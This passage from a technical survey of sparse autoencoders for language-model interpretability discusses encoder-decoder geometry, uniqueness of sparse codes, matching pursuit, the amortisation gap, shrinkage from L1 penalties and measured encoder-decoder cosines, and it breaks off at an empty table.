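The same assumption allows training to settle on particular decoder directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) considers two latents that are both active on most inputs. Rotating their directions within the plane they span can leave the reconstruction just as good, so the data don't determine which pair of directions is correct. If most inputs activate only one of the two, nearly every rotation makes the codes less sparse, which distinguishes the original directions from the rotated ones.

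### Crowding alone does not separate the two directions

One might expect that the more features a network packs into its dimensions, the further each encoder direction has to turn from its decoder direction. For linear readouts this is false. Suppose the decoder directions are evenly spread, in the sense that DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity. (Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame.) For unit vectors the multiple has to be m/d, and the best linear readout becomes

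e_i = d_i / (m/d + σ²),

which is parallel to d_i at every noise level. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane satisfy the condition, and so do the antipodal pair and three directions 120 degrees apart. In each case there is plenty of interference, but it is equally strong in every direction, so turning away from one neighbour gains nothing overall.

The encoder still needs a different length, because projecting onto unit-length d_i overstates the best estimate by a factor of m/d when there is no noise. Shi and colleagues show that the squared error of this projection is m/d times that of the best linear readout, or about seven times at the sizes above. Scaling the encoder direction down removes all of the excess error.

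Random directions behave similarly once there are many more of them than dimensions. For large d and m, with m above d and no noise, standard results on random matrices give a cosine of about √(1 − d/m) between e_i and d_i. That is 0.71 when there are twice as many features as dimensions and 0.93 for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions. In the previous section, 384 random directions in 512 dimensions gave 0.5. The cosine falls towards zero as the number of features approaches the number of dimensions, where the encoder can barely cancel the interference from all other features, and then rises again because cancelling all of it is no longer possible.

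Three things can still make the encoder and decoder directions differ. One is uneven overlap between features. In the three-feature example, the best linear readouts for features 1 and 3 have cosines of 0.96 and 0.94 with their decoder directions. The readout for feature 2 is exactly parallel to d_2 because features 1 and 3 are perpendicular, so together they interfere equally in every direction.

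Unequal or correlated coefficients have a similar effect even when the directions are evenly spread. For example, if three directions are 120 degrees apart and feature 1 has four times the variance of the others, the best linear readout for feature 2 is rotated 19 degrees away from d_2, towards the perpendicular of d_1.

The threshold can widen the gap further. In the three-feature example, the ReLU encoder has cosines of 0.8, 1 and 0.6, compared with 0.96, 1 and 0.94 for the linear readouts. In a linear readout for feature 1, a negative reading of feature 3 adds as much error as a positive one of the same size. A ReLU latent outputs zero for a negative reading, so feature 3 adds no error when it is active alone, and the encoder direction can turn far enough to cancel feature 2 completely.

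None of this puts a firm limit on the angle between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, stress that a readout needs e_i to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' decoder directions, however much those decoder directions overlap with one another. They construct an extreme case from nearly perpendicular vectors c_i by adding a large multiple of one shared vector to every decoder direction and the same multiple of a different shared vector to every encoder direction. With a multiple of 3, any two decoder directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each encoder direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own decoder direction. Linear readout still works if few features are active and the c_i overlap little enough.

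The construction shows what is possible, but it isn't optimal, because the vector added to the encoder directions does nothing useful and leaving it out would raise the cosine to about 0.32. Garg and colleagues also show that if both directions have length near 1 and the readout is nearly exact, the two must nearly coincide. A sparse autoencoder fixes only the length of its decoder vectors, so its encoder vectors can be long and at wide angles to them.

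### When only one sparse code fits

With more decoder directions than dimensions, an activation vector has infinitely many exact codes. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews when the sparsest of them is unique. This depends on the spark of the decoder matrix D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If two different codes give the same activation x, multiplying D by their difference gives zero, so the difference has at least spark(D) nonzero entries. A code with fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries is therefore sparser than every other exact code for x.

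In the three-feature example, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. Only codes with a single active feature are guaranteed to be unique, which is consistent with the problem with d_1 + d_3. For random directions, the spark is d + 1, the largest value possible, so codes with up to d/2 active entries are unique. In 2,304 dimensions, the limit is 1,152 active entries.

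Calculating the spark of a trained decoder would mean searching through subsets of its columns, which is hopeless at realistic sizes. The largest overlap between any two columns, the coherence μ, is easy to compute and gives a weaker guarantee. Take r unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are at most μ in size, and tabulate their dot products. Each row has a 1 on the diagonal, and the sizes of its other entries add up to at most (r − 1)μ. If that sum is below 1, the matrix is invertible and the vectors are independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k active entries is the unique sparsest one whenever

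k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Tropp writes in *The Sparsity Gap* that Gribonval and Nielsen proved this guarantee for general dictionaries, and that Donoho and Elad then derived it from the spark. The guarantee is usually associated with Donoho and Elad's 2003 paper.

The coherence can't be arbitrarily small. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, the Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.019, so even for an ideal dictionary of this size, the guarantee covers at most k = 26 active latents. Some of McDougall and colleagues' autoencoders use more than that, though their sizes differ from this example. A trained dictionary would do much worse than the ideal, since a single pair of latents with an overlap of 0.6 reduces the guarantee to k = 1. That pair sets μ for the whole dictionary, so the reduced guarantee applies even to the many inputs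 on which neither latent is active.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The limit is so low because it has to cover every possible combination of features, including those whose directions interfere the most. Tropp gives a classical example that works in 2,304 dimensions because 2,304 is 48 squared. The dictionary contains every spike (a vector with one nonzero entry) and every sine wave. Its coherence is 1/48, about as small as that of the ideal dictionary above. Yet a row of 48 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 48 sine waves, so the same vector has two entirely different codes of the same size. No guarantee based on μ alone can therefore allow many more active features than the square root of the dimension.

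Such coincidences are rare. Tropp shows that the sparsest code is almost always unique when the dictionary is evenly spread with moderately low coherence, the active directions are chosen at random, and their coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. This holds up to a number of active entries proportional to d/log m, which grows much faster than √d. Another of Tropp's results also assumes random coefficients but allows any linearly independent set of k active directions. A competing code that uses none of these directions must have more than √k/μ − k entries. With μ at the Welch limit and 100 active latents, too many for the worst-case guarantee to apply, the competing code would need at least 418 entries.

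These results are more applicable to autoencoders, but the features active in real text aren't selected at random. In the networks Prieto and colleagues studied, features that tended to occur together also had overlapping directions, so features with similar directions may be active together more often than they would be under Tropp's random selection.

A condition on groups of directions can hold even when one pair is close together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that, for some positive number γ, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every code v with at most 2k active entries. Two codes with k active entries each differ in at most 2k places, so under this condition they can give the same x only if they are the same code. The condition also limits the effect of small errors. If the activation vectors of two such codes differ by a small amount δ, the codes differ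 by at most δ/γ.

Peng and colleagues extend the argument from codes to whole dictionaries. They consider a network that builds its activations from features, with up to K active at once and every combination of K features occurring at sufficiently varied strengths. Any smaller dictionary that meets the same condition and reproduces all the activations exactly must use at least 2K directions on some inputs. They illustrate this with an invented word, "sidewalktree", for someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word shortens descriptions of the two together, but describing a tree on its own takes "sidewalktree" plus another invented word for the absence of a sidewalk.

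### One pass or a search

A unique sparse code is of little use if the encoder can't find it. For on-or-off features, a single pass with tied weights can find it if few enough features are active. If k features are active at strength 1, the projection is at most kμ for an absent feature and at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for a present one. A threshold can separate the two whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which is also the coherence limit for uniqueness. Unlike the uniqueness guarantee, this one depends on the features having equal strengths. If the weakest active feature has a tenth of the strength of the strongest, the condition becomes k < (1 + 0.1/μ)/2, and at the Welch limit the guarantee drops from 26 active features to 3.

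Shi and colleagues organise the theory of superposition around this difference between readouts. They distinguish linear maps, linear maps followed by a fixed nonlinearity such as a ReLU, and sparse optimisation, which solves a new problem for each input. A standard sparse autoencoder's encoder is in the second group. The table shows roughly how many dimensions each type of readout needs to handle every combination of k active features out of m, leaving out constants.

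| Readout | Task | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Estimate every coefficient to a fixed accuracy | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Detect on-or-off features | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
| Sparse optimisation | Recover every coefficient exactly | k log(m/k) | – |

Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a single pass needs, but only about doubles the number sparse optimisation needs. Both methods allow far more features than dimensions when few features are active.

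The requirements in the first two rows come from Garg and colleagues. The ReLU requirement follows because a ReLU never reverses the order of the values it receives. If the latent fires exactly when its feature is present, the projection must be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it, so a threshold on the linear projection would separate the inputs just as well.

The lower limit holds even when the encoder and decoder directions can differ, and the construction that nearly reaches it uses random directions with tied weights. Separate directions may improve a readout by a useful factor, but in the worst case they change how its requirements grow with k by at most logarithmic factors.

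The ReLU's advantage is in average performance. For example, it recovers the antipodal pair almost perfectly when both features are rare. Typical interference is also much smaller than the worst case. For evenly spread directions at the sizes above, the root-mean-square overlap equals the Welch figure of 0.019. If the overlaps have random signs, 26 features of strength 1 typically produce interference of about 0.10, compared with a worst case of 0.50. With 100 active features, the typical figure is about 0.19. Under a normal approximation, this would push about 80 of the 16,284 absent features past a threshold of 0.5, nearly as many as the 100 that are present. These errors would occur even though, with random directions, only one code that sparse would match the input.

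## How accurately can a single encoder layer recover the coefficients?

An encoder can get the support wrong, by leaving out a latent whose feature is present or turning on one whose feature is absent. It can also get the support right but give the latents the wrong activations. In the earlier example with d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), projecting the input (2.6, 0.8) onto the decoder directions gave the right support, but activations of 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1.

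To find out how much of an error comes from the encoder, one can hold the decoder fixed and compare the encoder's code with the best code for that decoder. The average difference in loss is the amortisation gap:

gap = average over x of [L(x, f(x)) − min_z L(x, z)]

Here L is the squared reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, f(x) is the encoder's code, and the minimum is taken over all possible codes z. The name comes from statistics, where amortised inference means doing an optimisation once, during training, and reusing the result on every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives two conditions for a gap of zero. The encoder must be expressive enough to return the best code for every activation vector, and training must find the weights that do it.

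A small gap in loss does not guarantee correct coefficients. In the three-feature example, the wrong code for d_1 + d_3 had a lower L1 penalty than the right one, so a perfect optimiser would return the wrong one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for how much more accurately a per-input search recovers the true code than the encoder does.

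### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) is one of the simplest ways to search for a sparse code. It uses only the decoder directions.

1. Set the remainder r equal to x, and set every coefficient to zero.
2. Project r onto each decoder direction and pick the latent with the largest projection.
3. Add that projection to the latent's coefficient.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution (the projection times the decoder direction) from r.
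5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds or when nothing useful remains in r.

The table applies this to the three-feature example, with d_3 = (0, 1), on inputs that the one-pass ReLU encoder got wrong.

| Input | One ReLU pass | Matching pursuit | Correct coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit of feature 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 units of feature 2 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
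| 2 units of feature 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 unit each of features 1 and 3 | 0.25, 3, 0 | 0.16, 1.4, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Matching pursuit recovers any feature that is active alone, at any strength, because a unit vector has a larger projection onto itself than onto any other unit vector. In the third row, the input (2, 0) has a projection of 1.2 onto d_2, but matching pursuit first subtracts two units of d_1, which leaves nothing to attribute to feature 2. A single encoder pass has no subtraction step, so it computes each latent's activation from x without accounting for which other latents have fired.

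The subtraction has the same effect as a separate encoder direction. After matching pursuit has selected d_1, the projection of the remainder onto d_2 equals (d_2 − 0.6 d_1)·x. This vector, d_2 − 0.6 d_1 = (0, 0.8), is parallel to e_2, the direction that cancels feature 1 exactly. A fixed encoder has to build this correction into its weights and apply it to every input, while matching pursuit applies it only after selecting feature 1. With more features than dimensions, no fixed direction can cancel all the other features, but matching pursuit only has to cancel the few it has selected.

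In the last row, the input (1, 1) is closer to d_2 than to d_1 or d_3, so the search wrongly picks feature 2 first and never removes it. The search can also pick the right latents but give them the wrong sizes. On (2.6, 0.8) with only d_1 and d_2 in the dictionary, the first two rounds give 2.6 and 0.64 instead of 2 and 1. A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit re-solves the sizes of all the selected latents after each pick, which here gives exactly 2 and 1.

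### A proof that one pass cannot be exact

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot always recover coefficients that a search could recover. They assume that there are more features than dimensions and that any combination of up to k features can be active, where k is at least two. They also assume that the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that sparse codes keep roughly their original lengths when the decoder maps them to activation vectors. Different sparse codes then produce different activation vectors, so each of these vectors has exactly one correct code.

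The proof is short. For non-negative coefficients, it comes down to what happens when a second feature joins the first.

1. When feature i is present alone with strength a_i, latent i must output a_i.
2. Adding feature j with strength a_j changes latent i's pre-activation by a_j (e_i·d_j). Latent i is active, so the ReLU passes this change straight through to its output.
3. The correct output is still a_i, so e_i·d_j must be zero.
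4. The same holds for every pair of features, so W_enc W_dec must be the identity matrix, which its limited rank rules out when there are more features than dimensions.

Adding a bias does not help, because a latent that outputs the right coefficient at every strength must have a bias of zero. The same argument applies to TopK and JumpReLU, since both leave the pre-activations of the selected latents unchanged.

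A ReLU encoder can't even identify the correct support on every input that the theorem covers. Latent i must be zero when feature j is present alone, however strong feature j is, so e_i·d_j can't be positive. Latent i must also be active when a very weak feature i is present with a strong feature j, so e_i·d_j can't be negative. So e_i·d_j would again have to be zero for every pair, which the rank limit rules out.

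However, the theorem is a worst-case result. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a ReLU autoencoder recovers most codes with high probability if the codes are random and the autoencoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. Both results can be true because the theorem shows only that the gap is above zero, so the gap can still be small.

O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its activations and the true coefficients. When they trained encoders directly on the true coefficients, a multilayer perceptron (an encoder with an extra hidden layer) scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the difference was slightly larger.

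Each method was then given the true dictionary and had only to find the coefficients. The multilayer perceptron beat the one-layer encoder by nearly 10%. Optimising the coefficients separately for each input, starting from the encoder's output, did best.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, this per-input optimisation lost its advantage. On the dictionary the sparse autoencoder had learned, it scored about the same as the autoencoder's own encoder. Sparse coding, which searches for codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Part of its lead may be because the coefficients followed a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of the active ones were negative, and a ReLU latent can't output a negative number. The lead also shrank when some features were much more common than others.

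Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate the two sources of error more directly. They trained autoencoders on some combinations of features and tested them on others. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. They then replaced the encoder with FISTA, a standard algorithm that solves the L1 problem for each input. This did not close the gap when FISTA used the autoencoder's own dictionary, but with the true dictionary it recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size they tried. They conclude that the main obstacle was the learned decoder directions, which often pointed well away from the true ones.

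This limits how much a better encoder can improve an autoencoder that has already been trained. The encoder may still have contributed to errors in the decoder during training, because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes.

### Encoders that take several steps

If the encoder's codes shape the dictionary, a stronger encoder has to be used during training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit as that encoder. The design, MP-SAE, runs a fixed number of rounds and trains the decoder through them. It has no encoder matrix, and so about half as many weights as an ordinary autoencoder of the same width.

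On images of handwritten digits, MP-SAE reconstructed better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level tested. With ten active latents, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, whereas the others levelled off. Its decoder directions overlapped more than theirs overall, but the ones it selected for any one image overlapped less. This fits the mechanism, since subtracting a selected direction's contribution removes most of what a similar direction would match. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders push training towards dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions, because those are the directions whose coefficients they can recover.

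A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested whether this matters for features that form a hierarchy. The synthetic data had 11 general features, three of which each had three specific features beneath them. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders blended the specific directions with the general ones, which is a form of absorption. MP-SAE recovered both levels when the overlap between features on the same level was low or moderate, but did worse when it was high. MP-SAE also reconstructed activations from four vision models better than the other designs at the same sparsity.

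*From Flat to Hierarchical* also reports that allowing more rounds of matching pursuit after training never makes the reconstruction worse, because each round reduces the squared length of the remainder by the square of the selected projection. In contrast, it reports that a TopK autoencoder trained with one value of k can get worse when k increases, because its decoder has adapted to sums of exactly as many directions as it used in training. The paper does not present MP-SAE as a better general-purpose design, and warns that a greedy search may do badly when features have no hierarchy or when there is a lot of noise.

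*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another kind of iteration, which follows a design that Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010. Its encoder updates the whole code at once, five times:

new z = AbsTopK(S z + W(x − b))

AbsTopK keeps the k entries of largest magnitude, regardless of sign. One choice sets W to the transpose of the decoder and the new matrix S to I − DᵀD. For unit-length directions, S then has zeros on its diagonal and −d_i·d_j elsewhere, so each active latent subtracts its interference from all the others. In the two-feature example, the estimates are 2.6 and 2.2 after the first step, 1.28 and 0.64 after the second, and 2.08 and 1.16 after the fifth, close to the correct 2 and 1.

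In the paper, S is learned instead of fixed, and results changed little between 3 and 10 steps. With 16,384 latents, this extra matrix has about 268 million entries, compared with 38 million in an encoder matrix for 2,304-dimensional activations.

### What each activation rule can detect

Most autoencoders in use still make a single pass, so the rule that turns pre-activations into activations determines which sets of latents can be active together. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which it fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), the paper behind that article, shows that the shape of this region depends on the encoder's architecture. For each latent to fire for only one concept, the concepts have to be arranged in regions of that shape.

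| Rule | When latent i fires | Shape of the region | Arrangement it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its pre-activation is above zero | Half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Its pre-activation is above its own threshold | Half-space | Same as for ReLU |
| TopK | Its pre-activation is among the k largest | Wedge | Each concept has its own range of angles, and all need about k latents |

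A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If two points lie on the side where a latent is inactive, so does every point between them. Latent 2 in the three-feature example therefore could not detect feature 2 at half strength, and JumpReLU has the same limitation. Hindupur and colleagues give other cases, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and features that depend on the length of the activation vector.

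TopK keeps the k latents with the largest pre-activations, so whether one latent fires depends on all the others. Without biases, doubling the input x doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so which latents fire depends only on the direction of x. With k = 1 and the decoder directions used as encoder directions, TopK selects the same latent as the first round of matching pursuit, so it handles the half-strength input correctly.

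With k = 2, the same encoder fails. The input (0.3, 0.4) has projections of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so TopK correctly gives latent 2 an activation of 0.5 but also wrongly activates latent 3 at 0.4. Matching pursuit would have stopped after one round because subtracting latent 2's contribution leaves a residual of zero.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on synthetic clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents were poor detectors of a cluster that no straight line separated from the others, and TopK also did poorly on it. In a second test, the clusters spanned different numbers of dimensions, and TopK had large reconstruction errors on those that needed more than k latents.

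The paper's own design, SpaDE, replaces projections with the squared distance from x to a learned point for each latent, so that a latent can respond to a bounded region. It then converts the distances to a sparse list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. SpaDE did well on both synthetic tests, and its latents were more specific to single concepts in a small language model and a vision model. But because the activations add up to one, the reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder directions (plus an offset). Each activation is therefore a share of the total and can't be used directly as the amount of a feature present.

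### How the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

Even with the correct support, an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty underestimates the coefficients. Take a single latent with a unit-length decoder direction d and an input x = a d, where a is positive. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf.

At f = a the reconstruction is perfect, and a tiny reduction in f adds almost nothing to the squared error. It does lower the penalty, at a constant rate of λ. The loss therefore falls until the two effects balance. Setting the derivative −2(a − f) + λ to zero gives

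f = a − λ/2,

or f = 0 if a is less than λ/2. A ReLU encoder can produce exactly this output with a bias of −λ/2.

With λ = 0.4, every coefficient shrinks by 0.2. A coefficient of 2 becomes 1.8, a loss of 10%. A coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3, a loss of 40%, and a coefficient of 0.2 becomes 0. Shrinkage therefore changes the ratios between coefficients and can change the support. Multiplying all the activations by a constant after training would not undo it.

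Even without a penalty, a negative bias that suppresses interference also lowers the activation when the feature is present, as in the two-feature example. A higher penalty and more interference therefore both make activations smaller.

### Separating detection from size

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed the Gated autoencoder to break this link. For each latent, the encoder computes two numbers from the same projection, each with its own bias. The first acts as a gate, which is open if the number is positive. The second also has its own scale, and gives the activation when the gate is open. The L1 penalty applies only to the first number, so it can discourage a latent from firing without making the activation smaller.

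An on-off gate has no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it open or closed as before. The design therefore adds a second reconstruction to the loss, which uses the gate's positive values as activations and a frozen copy of the decoder. This trains the gate to respond to directions that help reconstruct x. Freezing the copy stops the shrunken gate values from distorting the decoder.

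JumpReLU produces the same kind of output from a single projection. When a Gated encoder uses the same direction to compute the gate and the magnitude, the gate opens when the projection onto that direction crosses a threshold, so the output matches that of a JumpReLU unit with a suitable scale and bias. The table compares a ReLU latent with a JumpReLU unit for feature 1, both of which project onto d_1.

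| Input | Projection | ReLU with bias −0.6 | Threshold of 0.6 | Correct coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of feature 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit of feature 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 units of feature 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 units of feature 1 and 1 of feature 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |

The threshold fixes the first row, where the bias had removed more than half of the activation, but it doesn't remove interference that gets past the threshold. In the third row, the thresholded latent's false activation is twice as large as the ReLU latent's. In the last row, the ReLU latent is exactly right because its bias happens to equal the interference.

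JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents regardless of their size, so it doesn't shrink them. The count has the same gradient problem as the gate. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues solve it by estimating the gradient from inputs whose pre-activations are close to the threshold, where a small shift would change the count.

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so training adjusts its activations only to reduce the reconstruction error. It keeps the k largest pre-activations, so its effective threshold is the (k+1)th largest, which varies by input. Latents that are never among the top k receive no gradient and can stop firing permanently, so TopK training usually includes an extra loss to revive them.

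### Re-solving the sizes on a fixed support

Gao and colleagues proposed a direct test for shrinkage. It freezes the decoder and the set of latents active on each input, then recalculates those latents' values to minimise reconstruction error, keeping them non-negative. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 and dropping the rest. Bal trained an L1 and a TopK autoencoder on the network's activations, each with 128 latents and about four active at a time.

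| Autoencoder | Average L0 | Change in average activation | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 activations rose by almost a quarter, as the one-latent calculation predicts. The TopK activations did not change on average, so they had no systematic bias. The exact figures are specific to this small network and its penalty strength.

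The fall of 64.8% in TopK's error matters just as much for judging the encoder. Individual TopK activations were too high or too low, and the errors cancelled only in the average. Bal points out that gradient training does not solve for the sizes exactly. The amortisation gap provides another reason. If D_S contains only the decoder directions of the active latents, the sizes that minimise the error (ignoring the non-negativity constraint) are

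(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ x.

The matrix that multiplies x depends on which latents are active. In the two-feature example, the best estimate of feature 1's coefficient is the dot product of x with d_1 = (1, 0) when latent 1 is active alone, and with e_1 = (1, −0.75) when both latents are active. A one-pass encoder has to use the same direction in both cases.

Before refinement, the L1 autoencoder's average error across training runs was about a third higher than TopK's. If the reductions in the table apply to those averages, refinement would leave it with only about a third of TopK's error. That would mean the L1 autoencoder chose latents well enough for reconstruction, and that most of its disadvantage came from the sizes of their coefficients.

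### Features that vanish through interference

Some shrinkage remains even without the penalty. Besides the feature shrinking described earlier, Cui and colleagues show that interference can make active features vanish completely. In their example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart, with coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and a tied encoder with no bias and no penalty returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

The encoder causes only part of this error. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the activation vector unchanged. The original coefficients are therefore indistinguishable from 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the sparsest non-negative code for this input. Repeated rounds of matching pursuit converge to that code, which still misses the third feature. The one-pass encoder also misses the second and returns only half of that code's total.

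Cui and colleagues suggest changing the loss instead of the encoder. They give less weight to errors in dimensions of the activation vector that mix more features, so that training concentrates on dimensions where the features are easier to separate. They report that this makes the latents more interpretable. Reweighting the loss can't recover the third feature in this example, because the activation vector no longer contains the information.

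### When the length of the input affects the support

The length of an activation vector x can also distort the choice of latents. The projection of x onto a unit vector equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer x has larger projections at the same angles. This makes little difference under plain TopK, which compares latents only within the same token. But BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a projection of 6 from a vector of length 60 with a cosine of 0.1 ranks above a projection of 5 from a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5.

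*Size Doesn't Matter* (ICML 2026) argues that this wastes latents, because the language model rescales its activation vectors before each sublayer, which discards most of the information about their length. The paper replaces the projection with a learned blend of cosine similarity and length. Training could have restored the ordinary projection's full dependence on length, but no latent learned more than half of it.

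At the same reconstruction error, the new latents far more often matched concepts that people recognise. Reweighting the loss so that long and short vectors influenced training equally produced little of this gain, which suggests that the gain came from the encoder's scoring rule. The advantage did not hold for every task or at every depth in the model.

### Is better inference always better?

There is a case for keeping the one-pass encoder weak, even though these results make it look like a compromise for the sake of speed. Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the language model does not use, a concern that O'Neill and colleagues set out to test. The layers that read an activation vector are built largely from linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so they may not be able to detect a feature that takes a long search to find.

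O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because many rounds of attention and other computation produce an activation vector. That explains how a complicated representation could arise, but not how the next layer could read it in one step. However, several later layers together could extract what a single layer can't.

They trained three methods on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each method had 16,896 latents, of which they tested 500. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which examples would activate it. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how good these predictions were.

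| Method | Normalised squared error | Average L0 | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | About 0.6 |

The extra layer made the latents easier to explain, contrary to the worry that a stronger encoder would make them less natural. Sparse coding neither helped nor hurt, although O'Neill and colleagues think they did not train it well, and its L0 depends on treating very small values as zero. The original concern was that GPT-2 might not use the corresponding features, and a high F1 score can't rule this out because it only shows that a latent fires predictably.

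Synthetic data gives stronger evidence for caution because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The features were correlated, and many belonged to hierarchies. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents because, they argued, autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, even though their reconstructions were poor. They have an ordinary one-pass encoder and a loss that makes the first latents reconstruct the input without the rest.

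Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit was fitting superposition noise. With four times as many features as latents, much of each activation vector comes from features that the dictionary doesn't contain. Matching pursuit repeatedly picks the latent that best matches the remainder, so it will find some latent that overlaps with these missing features by chance, and using it lowers the error. A one-pass encoder is less able to exploit these overlaps. In the small experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, where sparse coding did best, the dictionary had room for every feature.

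Bal's toy network shows that reconstruction error can mislead in the same way even with a one-pass encoder. Raising k from 4 to 13 cut the TopK autoencoder's error by a factor of about 34, but the share of represented features with a closely matching decoder direction fell from 100% to 11%. On average, fewer than two of the 32 features were active at once, so most of the extra active latents did not correspond to a separate active feature.

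Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared per-input search on a learned dictionary with TopK autoencoders on real language models. They trained classifiers on the codes to predict labelled properties of text. Search did better on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B, and on Pythia-70M it was the only unsupervised method to beat classifiers trained on the raw activations. These scores measure how much useful information the codes carry, and a code can score well without its latents matching the model's own features one by one.

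## How far apart are encoder and decoder directions in trained autoencoders?

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, theory sets no firm limit on the angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The angle therefore has to be measured in trained autoencoders, usually as the cosine between the two directions. For comparison, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

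### The published measurements

The base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues showed that corresponding encoder and decoder directions can differ, but not how much they differ for a typical latent.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda found a median cosine of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The autoencoder had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, and was trained on the 2,048 neurons of another one-layer model. The median excludes latents that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, about 60% of the total. Among the rest, the distribution had a large peak near 0.5 and another near 0.75, which Nanda could not explain. Nanda also reports a bug that let the decoder vectors drift from unit length. Length does not affect a cosine, but a longer decoder vector weakens the L1 penalty on its latent, so the bug may have changed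 the learned directions.

The TopK autoencoder in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* is very different but gave a similar result, with a mean cosine of 0.57 between encoder and decoder directions. It had 9,216 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and used text embeddings of the abstracts of 153,000 machine-learning papers. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole abstract.

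*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* measured the cosine between encoder and decoder directions in two public collections of autoencoders for larger language models. In Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope's autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth. This gap may come from the autoencoders rather than the language models, because different teams trained the two collections and the Llama autoencoders had twice as many latents.

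The table compares these results with a baseline, the cosine between the best linear readout and its decoder direction if the decoder directions were random. As before, this baseline is √(1 − d/m) when all coefficients have the same variance and there is no noise.

| Activations | Latents | Dimensions | Measured cosine | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
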